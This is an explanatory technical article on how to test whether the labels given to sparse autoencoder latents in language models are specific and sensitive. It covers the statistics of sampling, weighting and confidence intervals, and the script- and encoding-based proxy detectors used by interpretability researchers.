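# Specificity and sensitivity tests for the labels of sparse autoencoder latents

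## What a latent's label claims and the two ways it can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into many units, called latents. Each latent then gets a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "political leaders", that describes the text that switches it on. An SAE can have thousands or millions of latents, so people who study or audit a model mostly work from the labels. A label implies both that the latent switches on only where the concept is present and that it switches on everywhere the concept is present. Either claim can be true when the other is false, so each needs its own test.

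### Tokens, activations and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers from that token and the text before it. This list is called the model's activation at that token, and it holds the information the layer has computed about the text so far.

In some parts of a model, each number in the list is the output of one artificial neuron. These numbers are often hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model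 has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

It does so in two steps. The first step, the encoder, computes one number for each latent. For a model activation x and latent number i,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights as long as x, the product eᵢ · x measures how far x points in the direction of eᵢ, and bᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose bᵢ is −1.5. If eᵢ · x is 2.1, the latent's activation fᵢ is 0.6. If eᵢ · x is 1.2, the sum is −0.3, so fᵢ is zero. A latent fires on a token when its activation is above a chosen threshold, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

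The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the model's activation from the latents that fired:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one that belongs to latent i, c is a fixed offset, and m is the number of latents, or the width of the SAE. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

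The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent activations. An active latent lowers the total loss only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different penalty, which multiplies each fᵢ by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, or a fixed length for dᵢ, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to match.

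Newer SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three: TopK SAEs keep only the k latents with the highest scores on each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the same selection across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. In all of these designs, a latent is either active or inactive on a given token, and the tests of a label depend on which it is.

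Typical SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and under 1% of them are active on a given input, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Templeton and colleagues trained three much larger SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

Only the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty determine what each SAE latent learns to respond to. The SAE is given no list of concepts such as French, bridges or deception. Huang and colleagues therefore call a latent "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept".

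### How a latent gets its label

Researchers label the latents afterwards, in a separate procedure. They run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, record where each latent fires, select some of those passages, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the label, and is typically 10 to 20 tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

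Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline for interpreting latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for an interpretation. They put the cost at 200 dollars per million latents.

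A latent's label depends on the passages used to write it. Many pipelines use the passages that activate the latent most. Paulo and colleagues found that this often gives concise, specific labels that fit the strongest examples but don't cover the rest of what the latent responds to. Drawing passages evenly from weak to strong activations risks the opposite, a label so broad that it captures nothing useful. Kim and colleagues point out that latents have no ground-truth explanations to compare labels against, and that the usual scores for labels, like the labels themselves, come from language models.

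A label is a guess about how a latent behaves on all text, based on a few dozen passages at most. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, treats a label that names a topic as an implicit but checkable prediction that the latent should respond to that content however it is phrased.

### Hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences

For a given latent and label, each token in a sample has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the latent fires and whether the concept the label names is present. If the latent fires, the outcome is a hit when the concept is present and a false alarm when it is absent. If the latent doesn't fire, the outcome is a miss when the concept is present and a correct silence when it is absent.

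Suppose a sample has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 10,000 belong to French text. A latent labeled "French text" fires on 6,000 tokens, and 5,400 of those are French.

| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 5,400 hits | 600 false alarms | 6,000 |
| Latent is silent | 4,600 misses | 989,400 correct silences | 994,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, written P(concept | fires). From the top row, it is 5,400 / 6,000 = 0.90. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires, written P(fires | concept). From the left-hand column, it is 5,400 / 10,000 = 0.54. Turner, Jermyn and Batson define the two words this way in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The label "French text" therefore describes well where this latent fires, but it is a poor guide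 to where French occurs because the latent fails to fire on nearly half of the French text.

Both numbers are necessary because either can be high while the other is low. A latent that fired on every token would have a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0.01, the base rate of French in the sample. A latent that fired only on a single French word would have perfect specificity but almost no sensitivity.

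In machine learning, these quantities are called precision (specificity) and recall (sensitivity). They are often combined into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.90 × 0.54 / 1.44 = 0.675. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data whose true features are known, treats each latent as a yes-or-no classifier for the true feature it matches best and scores it by precision, recall and F1.

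F1 is a better summary than plain accuracy because it leaves out the tokens on which a latent is correctly silent. The French latent is right on 99.48% of tokens, and even a latent that never fired would be right on 99%. But F1 does not show which claim has failed. A latent with a specificity of 0.54 and a sensitivity of 0.90 would have the same F1 of 0.675, although its label would need a quite different correction.

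### The clash with medical usage

Sensitivity means the same thing in medicine and in the SAE literature, but specificity does not. In medicine, specificity is the share of people without a condition whom a test correctly clears, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. By that definition, the French latent's specificity is the share of non-French tokens on which it does not fire, which is 989,400 / 990,000, or 0.9994. As the SAE literature uses the word, the latent's specificity is 0.90. The medical name for that quantity is positive predictive value, which *Comparing traditional natural language processing and large language models for mental health* equates with precision in machine learning.

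Medical specificity would be nearly useless here. Each latent fires on very few tokens, so almost any latent would score high. A latent that fired on 6,000 tokens chosen at random would have a medical specificity of 0.994, barely below the French latent's 0.9994, but its specificity in the sense of the SAE literature would be 0.01, compared with the French latent's 0.90.

Precision, however, depends on the base rate. In medicine, sensitivity and specificity stay fairly stable for a given test, but predictive values change with how common the condition is. If half of the sample were French and the latent kept firing at the same rates on French and on other text, its specificity, measured as precision, would rise from 0.90 to about 0.999. A specificity figure therefore means little without the base rate.

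"Sensitivity" has a second use in the field. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to its activating examples. Huang and colleagues define it as the probability that a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. Neither definition involves a label. If the French latent fired reliably on French recipes and on nothing else, it could score close to 1 on the first measure and still have a low sensitivity for the label "French text".

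### What activating examples can and cannot reveal

People usually check a label by reading passages on which the latent fires, all of which come from the top row of the table. Someone who reads a random sample of 100 of the French latent's firings should find about ten that are not French, which gives a fair estimate of the latent's specificity. But even reading all 6,000 firings would tell them nothing about its sensitivity.

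For the same 6,000 firings, the latent's sensitivity depends on how many French tokens are in the rest of the sample. If the sample contains 5,400 French tokens in total, the latent fired on all of them and its sensitivity is 1, but if it contains 54,000, its sensitivity is 0.10. The activating examples are identical in both cases, so a language model that writes labels from them would write the same label.

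Reading random passages from the silent row doesn't help much either. Only 4,600 of the 994,000 silent tokens are French, so a reader would go through more than 200 tokens, on average, to find each miss. Measuring sensitivity requires first finding instances of the concept without using the latent, then checking whether the latent fired on them.

Karne found that a latent can miss many sentences on its labeled topic even when the label largely fits its top examples. He studied latents from Google's Gemma 3 27B that had topic labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. He then tried the same sentences in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. One latent labeled "political leaders" fired on three versions of a news sentence about a leader named Hu but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. At the deepest layer he tested, such latents missed 7.3% of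 English rewordings and 30.1% of the Serbian versions. Yet when he checked a sample of the failing latents by hand, their labels were largely accurate for their top examples. He also notes that another latent may fire instead, so a miss by one latent does not prove that the SAE has lost the concept.

Activating examples can also hide false alarms if they include only the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations. The Golden Gate Bridge latent described by Templeton and colleagues activates most strongly on references to the bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. An easy remedy is to sample activations of every strength, but no sample of activations can reveal a miss, because a miss is a case where the latent fails to activate.

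### Why early work put specificity first

Bricken and colleagues set out to show that latents are less polysemantic than neurons, meaning less prone to fire on unrelated things. They also try to establish high sensitivity, but they say that they "take pains" over specificity because it matters more for ruling out polysemanticity. A latent that fires almost only in one rare context has little room for a second, unrelated meaning, even if it often fails to fire in that context. For example, a latent that misses half of all French text can still be specific to French.

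The argument is limited because a specificity of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the firings unexplained. The French latent's 600 false alarms could be scattered noise, or they could all be, say, chemical formulas, which would be a second meaning, and we would have to read them to find out. Bricken and colleagues also chose the latents for this part of their study because simple rules could detect the concepts, and they openly say they cherry-picked them. The best known of these is the Arabic script latent.

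Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues dropped sensitivity from the list. They tried to show that their example latents were specific and influenced the model's behaviour, but explained that sensitivity had proved harder to measure. It is difficult to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. Many latents may also represent something narrower than their labels, in which case text chosen to fit the label will often fail to activate them. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the latent for the bridge activated strongly on each. This is encouraging, but it covers only one latent, and an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about the easiest example of the concept.

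The order of importance changes for other uses of a latent. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent whose activating texts are all harmful requests. If it fires on every harmful request, researchers can trace its role to learn how the model handles such requests in general. If it fires on only an arbitrary subset, their findings apply only to that subset, and a monitor built on the latent would miss the rest.

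## Setting up the test: unit, threshold and sample

Two people can test the same latent against the same label and get very different numbers if they word the concept differently, score different units of text, set different thresholds for firing, use different corpora or give the model different amounts of context. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 published ways of checking such labels into one framework and classifies their differences by metric, source of the judgements about the concept, granularity and dataset.

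### The wording of the concept

Widening a label can raise its specificity but never lower it. Sensitivity falls if the latent does not fire on the added instances. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. Shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" therefore scores 1 on both measures. "Animal" also has a specificity of 1, but its sensitivity is only 0.5 because the neuron does not fire on three of the six animals. "Dog" has a sensitivity of 1, but its specificity is 0.67 because one of the three firings is on a cat.

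They then tested many metrics on real units in vision and language models. In one test, they doubled the concept's instances by marking random extra inputs as containing it. A score based only on P(concept | fires) did not fall for any unit, so specificity alone cannot detect a label that is too broad. In another test, they deleted a random half of the concept's instances, and a score based only on P(fires | concept) fell for only 46% of units. The F1 score and the correlation between activation and concept passed both tests.

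A tester should fix a label's wording before looking at the results. The Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. Those firings count as hits if the label is "Arabic script" but as false alarms if it is "Arabic language". Many concepts are also a matter of degree, so the wording needs a cutoff, such as counting the concept as present when at least half of the raters see it.

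The names of the measures also need checking, because precision and recall can swap meanings between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the latent's firing, whereas other work treats the firing as a detector of the concept. Their recall is therefore specificity, and their precision is sensitivity.

### Tokens or snippets

A tester can score each token separately, or split the text into snippets and count the latent as firing on a snippet if it is active on any token in it. The second method usually raises sensitivity but can greatly reduce specificity.

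The French latent from the previous section fires on 54% of French tokens and on 600 of the 990,000 others. Suppose the same million tokens are cut into about 7,800 snippets of 128 tokens, and the French fills 78 of them. If the misses are scattered, the latent will fire somewhere in every French snippet, and its sensitivity will rise from 0.54 to 1. If the 600 false positives are scattered too, they will fall in about 580 other snippets, and specificity will drop from 0.90 to 78/658, or 0.12. If they come in clumps of ten, they will fall in only 60 snippets, and specificity will be 0.57.

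Misses can also cluster. If the latent doesn't fire anywhere in some French documents, its sensitivity will be close to 0.54 on snippets as well. Scoring both tokens and snippets is therefore useful, because a large gap between the two sensitivities means that the latent fires in most French passages but misses tokens within them.

Tokens are a natural unit when a rule can locate the concept exactly, but the score still depends on how the model divides text. Bricken and colleagues note that many Arabic characters take two tokens, and that their latent typically fires only on the last one. Scoring by token counts the first half of each such character as a miss, while scoring by character counts no misses. For a topic, snippets make more sense, since nobody can say whether the word "the" in an article on neuroscience is an instance of neuroscience. Researchers at Anthropic used 128-token snippets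 to test broad topics like this.

### The firing threshold

Raising the threshold above zero cannot increase sensitivity, because it can turn hits into misses but never the reverse. Specificity usually rises, because false alarms tend to be weak. For the Arabic latent, 25% of the weakest activations are on Arabic script, compared with 98% of activations above 5.

Reporting specificity for several bands of activation shows differences that a single figure hides. Suppose a latent has 8,000 weak firings with a specificity of 0.50 and 2,000 strong ones with a specificity of 0.98. Its overall specificity, weighted by the number of firings in each band, is about 0.60. A threshold that drops the weak band raises specificity to 0.98 but also discards 4,000 of the 5,960 firings that match the label, so sensitivity falls by two thirds.

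Researchers studying ordinary neurons, which have no natural zero, often count a fixed share of the inputs as firings, such as the 5% with the highest activations. This fixes the firing rate regardless of how common the concept is, which limits the possible scores. With a 5% share, specificity cannot exceed 0.20 for a concept that occurs in 1% of inputs, and sensitivity cannot exceed 0.50 for one that occurs in 10%. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one share that works for all neurons, and picked theirs on a small validation set. Researchers who try several thresholds for latents should likewise choose the threshold on one sample and report results from another.

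### The corpus and the context

The corpus determines how common the concept is and what forms it takes. If a latent labelled "French text" fires on French recipes but not on French contracts, its sensitivity will be high on a cookery site and low on a legal archive. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to text similar to the test corpus. The test should also exclude the passages used to write the label, since the label already fits them.

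The sample must be large because many latents rarely fire. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens for each SAE and kept only latents with at least 15 activating examples, or at least 7.5 per million tokens. Concepts can be just as rare. Anthropic's researchers found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in 160,000 snippets to measure anything.

A latent's activation at a token depends on the text before that token, so cutting the context can stop it from firing. Tian and colleagues shortened their activating examples to ten tokens on either side of the firing, and many latents no longer fired on their own examples. They kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples. Together, this filter and the rarity filter removed 35% of latents on average in SAEs with widths of about 4,000 to 65,000. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set trained on Google's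 Gemma 2 models, the two filters removed 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The context filter limits misses that come from truncation rather than the label, but it also biases the results towards latents that need little context, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge.

The judge should see the same text as the model. If the model reads 2,048 tokens and the judge sees only the last 128, the latent may respond to something in the earlier text, and the judge will record a false alarm. The judge also should not see text that comes after the token being judged. If only the last word of a sentence reveals that it is about a bridge, a latent's inactivity on the earlier words should not count as a miss.

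### Estimating the two measures from samples

Researchers can estimate a latent's specificity from a random sample of its firings, and its sensitivity from a random sample of instances of the concept. Drawing the second sample requires a list of instances, which can come from a rule, a hand-labeled corpus or a judge's verdicts.

Where no such list exists, the tester can work from the latent's firings and silences. Let π be the firing rate, the share of all tokens on which the latent fires. Let p be its specificity, and let q be the share of silent tokens on which the concept is present. Hits then make up πp of all tokens and misses make up (1 − π)q. Every instance of the concept is one or the other, so

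sensitivity = πp / (πp + (1 − π)q)

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) uses the same estimate for searches of legal archives, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found.

Suppose the latent fires on one token in a thousand (π = 0.001), and the concept is present in a fraction p = 0.9 of the tokens where it fires and q = 0.0005 of the tokens where it is silent. Hits are then 0.0009 of all tokens and misses about 0.0005, so sensitivity is 0.0009 / 0.0014, or about 0.64. The latent misses more than a third of the concept's instances, even though only one silent token in 2,000 contains the concept, because there are 999 silent tokens for every firing.

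Suppose a tester who does not know q reads 1,000 random silent tokens and finds no instance. Putting q = 0 into the formula gives a sensitivity of 1. But if q were 0.003, there would still be a 5% chance of finding nothing, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The sensitivity would then be 0.0009 / 0.0039, or 0.23, so the sample is compatible with anything from 0.23 to 1. In general, finding no instance in n random silent tokens shows only that q is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

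When the true q is 0.0005, 61% of samples of 1,000 contain no instance and give an estimate of 1. One instance gives 0.47 and two give 0.31, so no sample of this size can give the true value of 0.64. The average estimate is about 0.78, which is too high. Webber shows the same bias in an example with a true recall of 0.25, where samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 0.31. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to take a smaller sample, because it is less likely to turn up a miss and so can improve the system's apparent recall.

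To show that the latent's sensitivity is at least 0.90, the tester would have to read about 30,000 silent tokens and find no instance of the concept. The judge would also have to be almost perfect. A judge that wrongly reports the concept on 1% of tokens would find about ten false instances in every 1,000 silent tokens, which would lower the estimated sensitivity to 0.08. Judges report few instances among random silent tokens, so checking each one by hand is worthwhile.

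### Enriched samples and how to reweight them

Rare concepts need enriched samples, which contain many more instances of the concept than random text does. The tester runs a detector that takes little compute, such as a keyword list or a small classifier, over the silent tokens, sorts them into groups (strata) by score, and samples the higher-scoring groups more heavily. The following example uses a million tokens and the same latent as before, which fires 1,000 times and has 900 hits.

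| Detector's score | Silent tokens | Tokens sampled | Instances found | Estimated instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Low | 989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting multiplies the number of instances found in each group by the size of the group and divides by the number of tokens sampled from it. Each sampled token in the high group stands for 2.5 tokens, and each one in the low group stands for 989. The estimated number of misses is 490, so sensitivity is 900 / 1,390, or 0.65. Without the weights, the 169 instances in 2,300 silent tokens would give a q of 0.073 and a sensitivity of 0.01. A plain random sample of 2,300 silent tokens would have contained about one instance.

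The estimate of q is unbiased even with a poor detector, provided every silent token has some chance of selection. A poor detector leaves more instances in the low-scoring group, where each one found gets a very large weight. This group is also the weak point of the example. If the tester finds nothing in 1,000 low-scoring tokens, there could still be nearly 3,000 more misses, and the sensitivity could be as low as 0.21. If the tester reads 30,000 and still finds nothing, it could be as low as 0.60. Enrichment gives a much better estimate, but any guarantee about sensitivity still depends on how many low-scoring tokens the tester has read.

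Other fields use the method for the same reason. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend it for estimating how much illegal content a platform's filters catch, with a trained classifier to form the groups. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares it with random sampling on a classifier that picks out paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but reduced the spread of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

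A finer version gives each item its own chance of selection and weight. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for neurons in vision models, where labelling every image for a single neuron would have cost about 600 dollars. They favoured images where the neuron's activation was unusual and an image-and-text model that takes little compute gave a strong prediction about the concept. They then weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Sampling by activation alone also reduced the number of labels needed, but by less.

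An enriched sample is misleading without weights. A common shortcut is to mix the most strongly activating inputs with an equal number of random ones and score the mixture unweighted. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, doubling the concept's instances at random lowered the correlation score for 99.9% of units under uniform sampling, but for only 60% with this mixture. The random half is too small to contain many misses, so a label that is far too broad can still score well.

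### How specificity changes with the base rate

A formula shows how far specificity moves with the base rate when a latent's firing rates on the concept and on other text stay fixed. Write β for the base rate, h for the hit rate, which is the sensitivity, and a for the false-alarm rate, the share of tokens without the concept on which the latent fires. Then

specificity = βh / (βh + (1 − β)a)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) plots this curve for a hypothetical classifier with h = 0.6 and a = 0.001. Four points on it are:

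| Base rate | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 |

A test set with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept would make this latent look almost perfect, but in a corpus where the concept occurs once in a thousand tokens, most of the latent's firings would be false alarms. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns against this mistake, which people make when they keep all the examples of a rare class and discard most of the others. Measuring h and a on the balanced set and then putting the real base rate into the formula corrects it.

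The correction assumes that h and a stay the same in the new corpus, which is doubtful when the kind of text also changes. If most of the French latent's false alarms are on chemical formulas, its false-alarm rate will be much higher in chemistry papers than in novels. Small errors in estimating a also matter. At a base rate of 0.1%, doubling a from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts specificity from 0.38 to 0.23, so the tester needs a large sample of text without the concept.

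### Sample sizes and confidence intervals

With a simple random sample of firings, or of the concept's instances, the measure is an ordinary proportion. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for four sample sizes.

| Sample size | Observed share 0.50 | Observed share 0.90 | Observed share 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37–0.63 | 0.79–0.96 | 0.93–1 |
| 100 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.96–1 |
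| 400 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99–1 |
| 1,000 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.996–1 |

A hundred firings are enough to tell a specificity of 0.90 from one of 0.70, but not from one of 0.85. The textbook interval, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0 and 1, and for 100 hits out of 100 it has zero width. Webber found that with samples of 20, intervals of this kind contained the true value 85% of the time on average instead of the intended 95%, while Wilson intervals contained it 95% of the time.

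These intervals assume that the items are independent, but tokens from the same document are usually related. A hundred firings from three French novels therefore provide much less information than a hundred from a hundred websites. The simplest safeguard is to take only one item from each document, or to resample whole documents when computing the interval.

The interval for a sensitivity estimated from firings and silences needs a different calculation, because the estimate combines two uncertain proportions. Webber compared nine methods and recommends simulation. For a large corpus, a close approximation is to draw p from a beta distribution with parameters "instances found + 0.5" and "non-instances found + 0.5", draw q in the same way from the silent sample, and compute the sensitivity. This is repeated many thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. For a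 latent with π = 0.001, 90 hits among 100 firings and no instance among 1,000 silent tokens, the interval is about 0.26 to almost 1. With five instances among 10,000 silent tokens, it is roughly 0.45 to 0.82.

Most of that width comes from q, so most of the tokens read should be silent ones. In Webber's simulations, drawing 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest came close to giving the narrowest possible interval for recall across a range of cases. This split makes the estimate of specificity less precise, because that estimate depends entirely on the firings.

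## Building a proxy detector from a script or an encoding

For a few concepts, a short program can find the instances that a sensitivity test needs. Bricken and colleagues wrote such programs, which they call proxies, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, which encodes binary data as ordinary characters. A proxy needs little computation, so it can score millions of tokens, including those on which the latent doesn't activate, which are too numerous to read by hand. But a proxy only approximates the concept, and its errors look like errors of the latent.

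### The score and the reason for the logarithm

All four proxies estimate the same quantity. For a string s that ends at the token under test,

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s | context) is the probability of the string in the kind of text the label names, and P(s) is its probability in the whole corpus. The score is the natural logarithm of P(s | context) / P(s), so 0 means the string is equally probable in both, +2.3 means it is ten times as probable in the context, and −2.3 means it is a tenth as probable.

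Bricken and colleagues chose this log-likelihood ratio because of how a latent affects the model's output. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and exponentiates the logits to get probabilities, so adding log 10 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by ten. In the one-layer model they studied, an active latent changes each logit roughly in proportion to its activation. Their intuition is that training will push such latents to track log-likelihoods, since these are the natural units for adjusting a logit. The argument is weaker for deeper models, where a latent's effect passes through more layers before reaching the logits. A tester who only needs to know whether the concept is present can use the score without accepting the argument.

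### The probability of a string in ordinary text

To estimate P(s), Bricken and colleagues multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in the string:

P(s) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ)

The formula treats tokens as independent, even though "York", for example, follows "New" far more often than chance. The examples below assume that every token has a frequency of 10⁻⁵, so a two-token string has P(s) = 10⁻¹⁰.

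### DNA and base64

The DNA proxy models a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. The base64 proxy gives a probability of 1/64 to each of the 64 permitted characters (upper-case and lower-case letters, digits, "+" and "/"). It gives any other character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ rather than zero, so that one stray character lowers a string's score by 23 instead of ruling the string out.

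Both probabilities are products, so the score is a sum with one term per token. A token with frequency p and n permitted characters adds log(1/p) − n log 4 to the DNA score, or log(1/p) − n log 64 to the base64 score. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵, these terms are 11.5 − 1.39n and 11.5 − 4.16n. The table applies these formulas to six strings, using the 10⁻¹⁰ penalty for forbidden characters in both proxies.

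| String | Number of tokens | Proxy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 1 | DNA | +7.4 |
| (CAT | 2 | DNA | −4.2 |
| CATGAC | 2 | DNA | +14.7 |
| TGG AGT | 2 | DNA | −8.3 |
| bridge | 1 | base64 | −13.4 |
| 8 hexadecimal characters | 4 | base64 | +12.8 |

By this calculation, "CAT" is about 1,600 times more probable in DNA than in ordinary text, even if it comes from "(CAT scan)". Bricken and colleagues therefore always score at least two tokens together. The bracket then makes the score negative, while a second DNA token raises the score of a real sequence. They report that their proxy still doesn't fire on DNA written in groups of three, such as "TGG AGT", because of the space.

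The base64 proxy gives "bridge" a strongly negative score, even though every letter in it is a permitted base64 character. Tokenizers store common words whole, so "bridge" is a single token. Random characters break into many short tokens, and each one adds to the score. In effect, the proxy detects permitted characters that are split into short tokens.

Hexadecimal strings also fit this description. Programmers use them for colours, identifiers and checksums, and they contain only the digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits. Eight such characters in four tokens have a probability of 64⁻⁸ under the base64 model and 10⁻²⁰ in ordinary text. The ratio is about 350,000, so the score, which is its logarithm, is 12.8. The proxy is too broad, and Bricken and colleagues found that hexadecimal strings activated it. The result depends on the tokenizer. If the same eight characters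 formed only two tokens, the score would be −10.2.

A second proxy, for hexadecimal, can separate the two encodings. It gives each character a probability of 1/16 and scores the same four-token string at 23.9, which is 11.1 higher than the base64 model's score. Assigning each string to the model with the higher score would remove most of these false positives. It would rarely misclassify real base64, because only about one in 65,000 random eight-character base64 strings consists entirely of hexadecimal characters.

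The sign of these scores is more reliable than their size. The probability of a string s in the whole corpus must be at least P(context) × P(s | context), so a true log-likelihood ratio cannot exceed log(1/P(context)). Ten DNA tokens of three letters each would score +73.5, which could be correct only if DNA made up less than one part in 10³¹ of the corpus. The score is too high because P(s) is estimated by multiplying token frequencies, which makes any long run of rare tokens look almost impossible. Bricken and colleagues found that the DNA scores fell into two separate groups, and they used only the sign.

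### Arabic and Hebrew script

Treating letters as random would be a poor model of Arabic, which has common and rare words like any other language. Bricken and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which expresses the unknown probability in terms of ones that are easier to estimate:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

When this replaces P(s | Arabic) in the score, P(s) cancels:

score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

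The token frequencies no longer matter. Only the probability that the string is in Arabic script and the base rate of Arabic script in the corpus remain.

P(Arabic | s), the probability that a string s is Arabic, is easy to compute because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, groups characters into blocks by script. The Arabic blocks include U+0600 to U+06FF and U+0750 to U+077F. The proxy sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Running the same check on a random sample of the corpus gives the base rate.

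Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so any string entirely in Arabic script scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, regardless of its length, while a string containing any non-Arabic character scores −16.4. Apart from the fragments of characters described below, the proxy has only these two values, so it is close to a yes-or-no classifier. The Hebrew proxy works the same way, with its own Unicode blocks and base rate.

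Spaces and most punctuation marks belong to no particular script, and the proxy counts them as non-Arabic. A latent that stays active on the spaces in an Arabic sentence will therefore appear to have false alarms. A tester can avoid this by excluding shared characters from the count or by assigning them the script of the surrounding letters.

Tokens that encode only part of a character need separate treatment. When an Arabic letter takes two tokens, each token is one of the letter's two bytes, such as D8 and AB for ث. AB alone is ambiguous because it is also the second byte of the Russian letter Ы. For such a token, Bricken and colleagues estimated P(Arabic | s) by sampling its occurrences and taking the fraction that came from Arabic script.

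A threshold of zero can be too lenient for fragments, because the score is positive whenever P(Arabic | s) is above the base rate of 0.13%. A fragment that came from Arabic in only 1% of its occurrences would still score +2.0. Counting only tokens that are more likely than not to be Arabic would require a threshold of about 6.0.

### Choosing where the string begins

Earlier tokens can affect a latent's activation, so the proxy has to include them too. Bricken and colleagues score many strings that all end at the token under test but begin at different points, and keep the highest score. They call these strings prefixes.

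For a DNA sequence in an English article, the highest-scoring string normally starts at the first token of the sequence and leaves out the English. In an Arabic sentence, any string that crosses a space scores −16.4, but the string that begins after the space scores +6.6, so the proxy detects the new word. The second half of ث, AB, is ambiguous alone, but the maximum also covers the two-token string D8 AB, which is a complete Arabic letter and gets the full score. The first half, D8, is scored without the second because the proxy does not use later tokens.

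For the DNA and base64 proxies, one pass through the text is enough to find the maximum. Write cₜ for what token t adds to the score, and Mₜ for the best score of any string that ends at token t. Then

Mₜ = cₜ + max(0, Mₜ₋₁)

Including the earlier tokens raises the score only if their own best score, Mₜ₋₁, is positive. If the string must have at least two tokens, the best score is cₜ + Mₜ₋₁.

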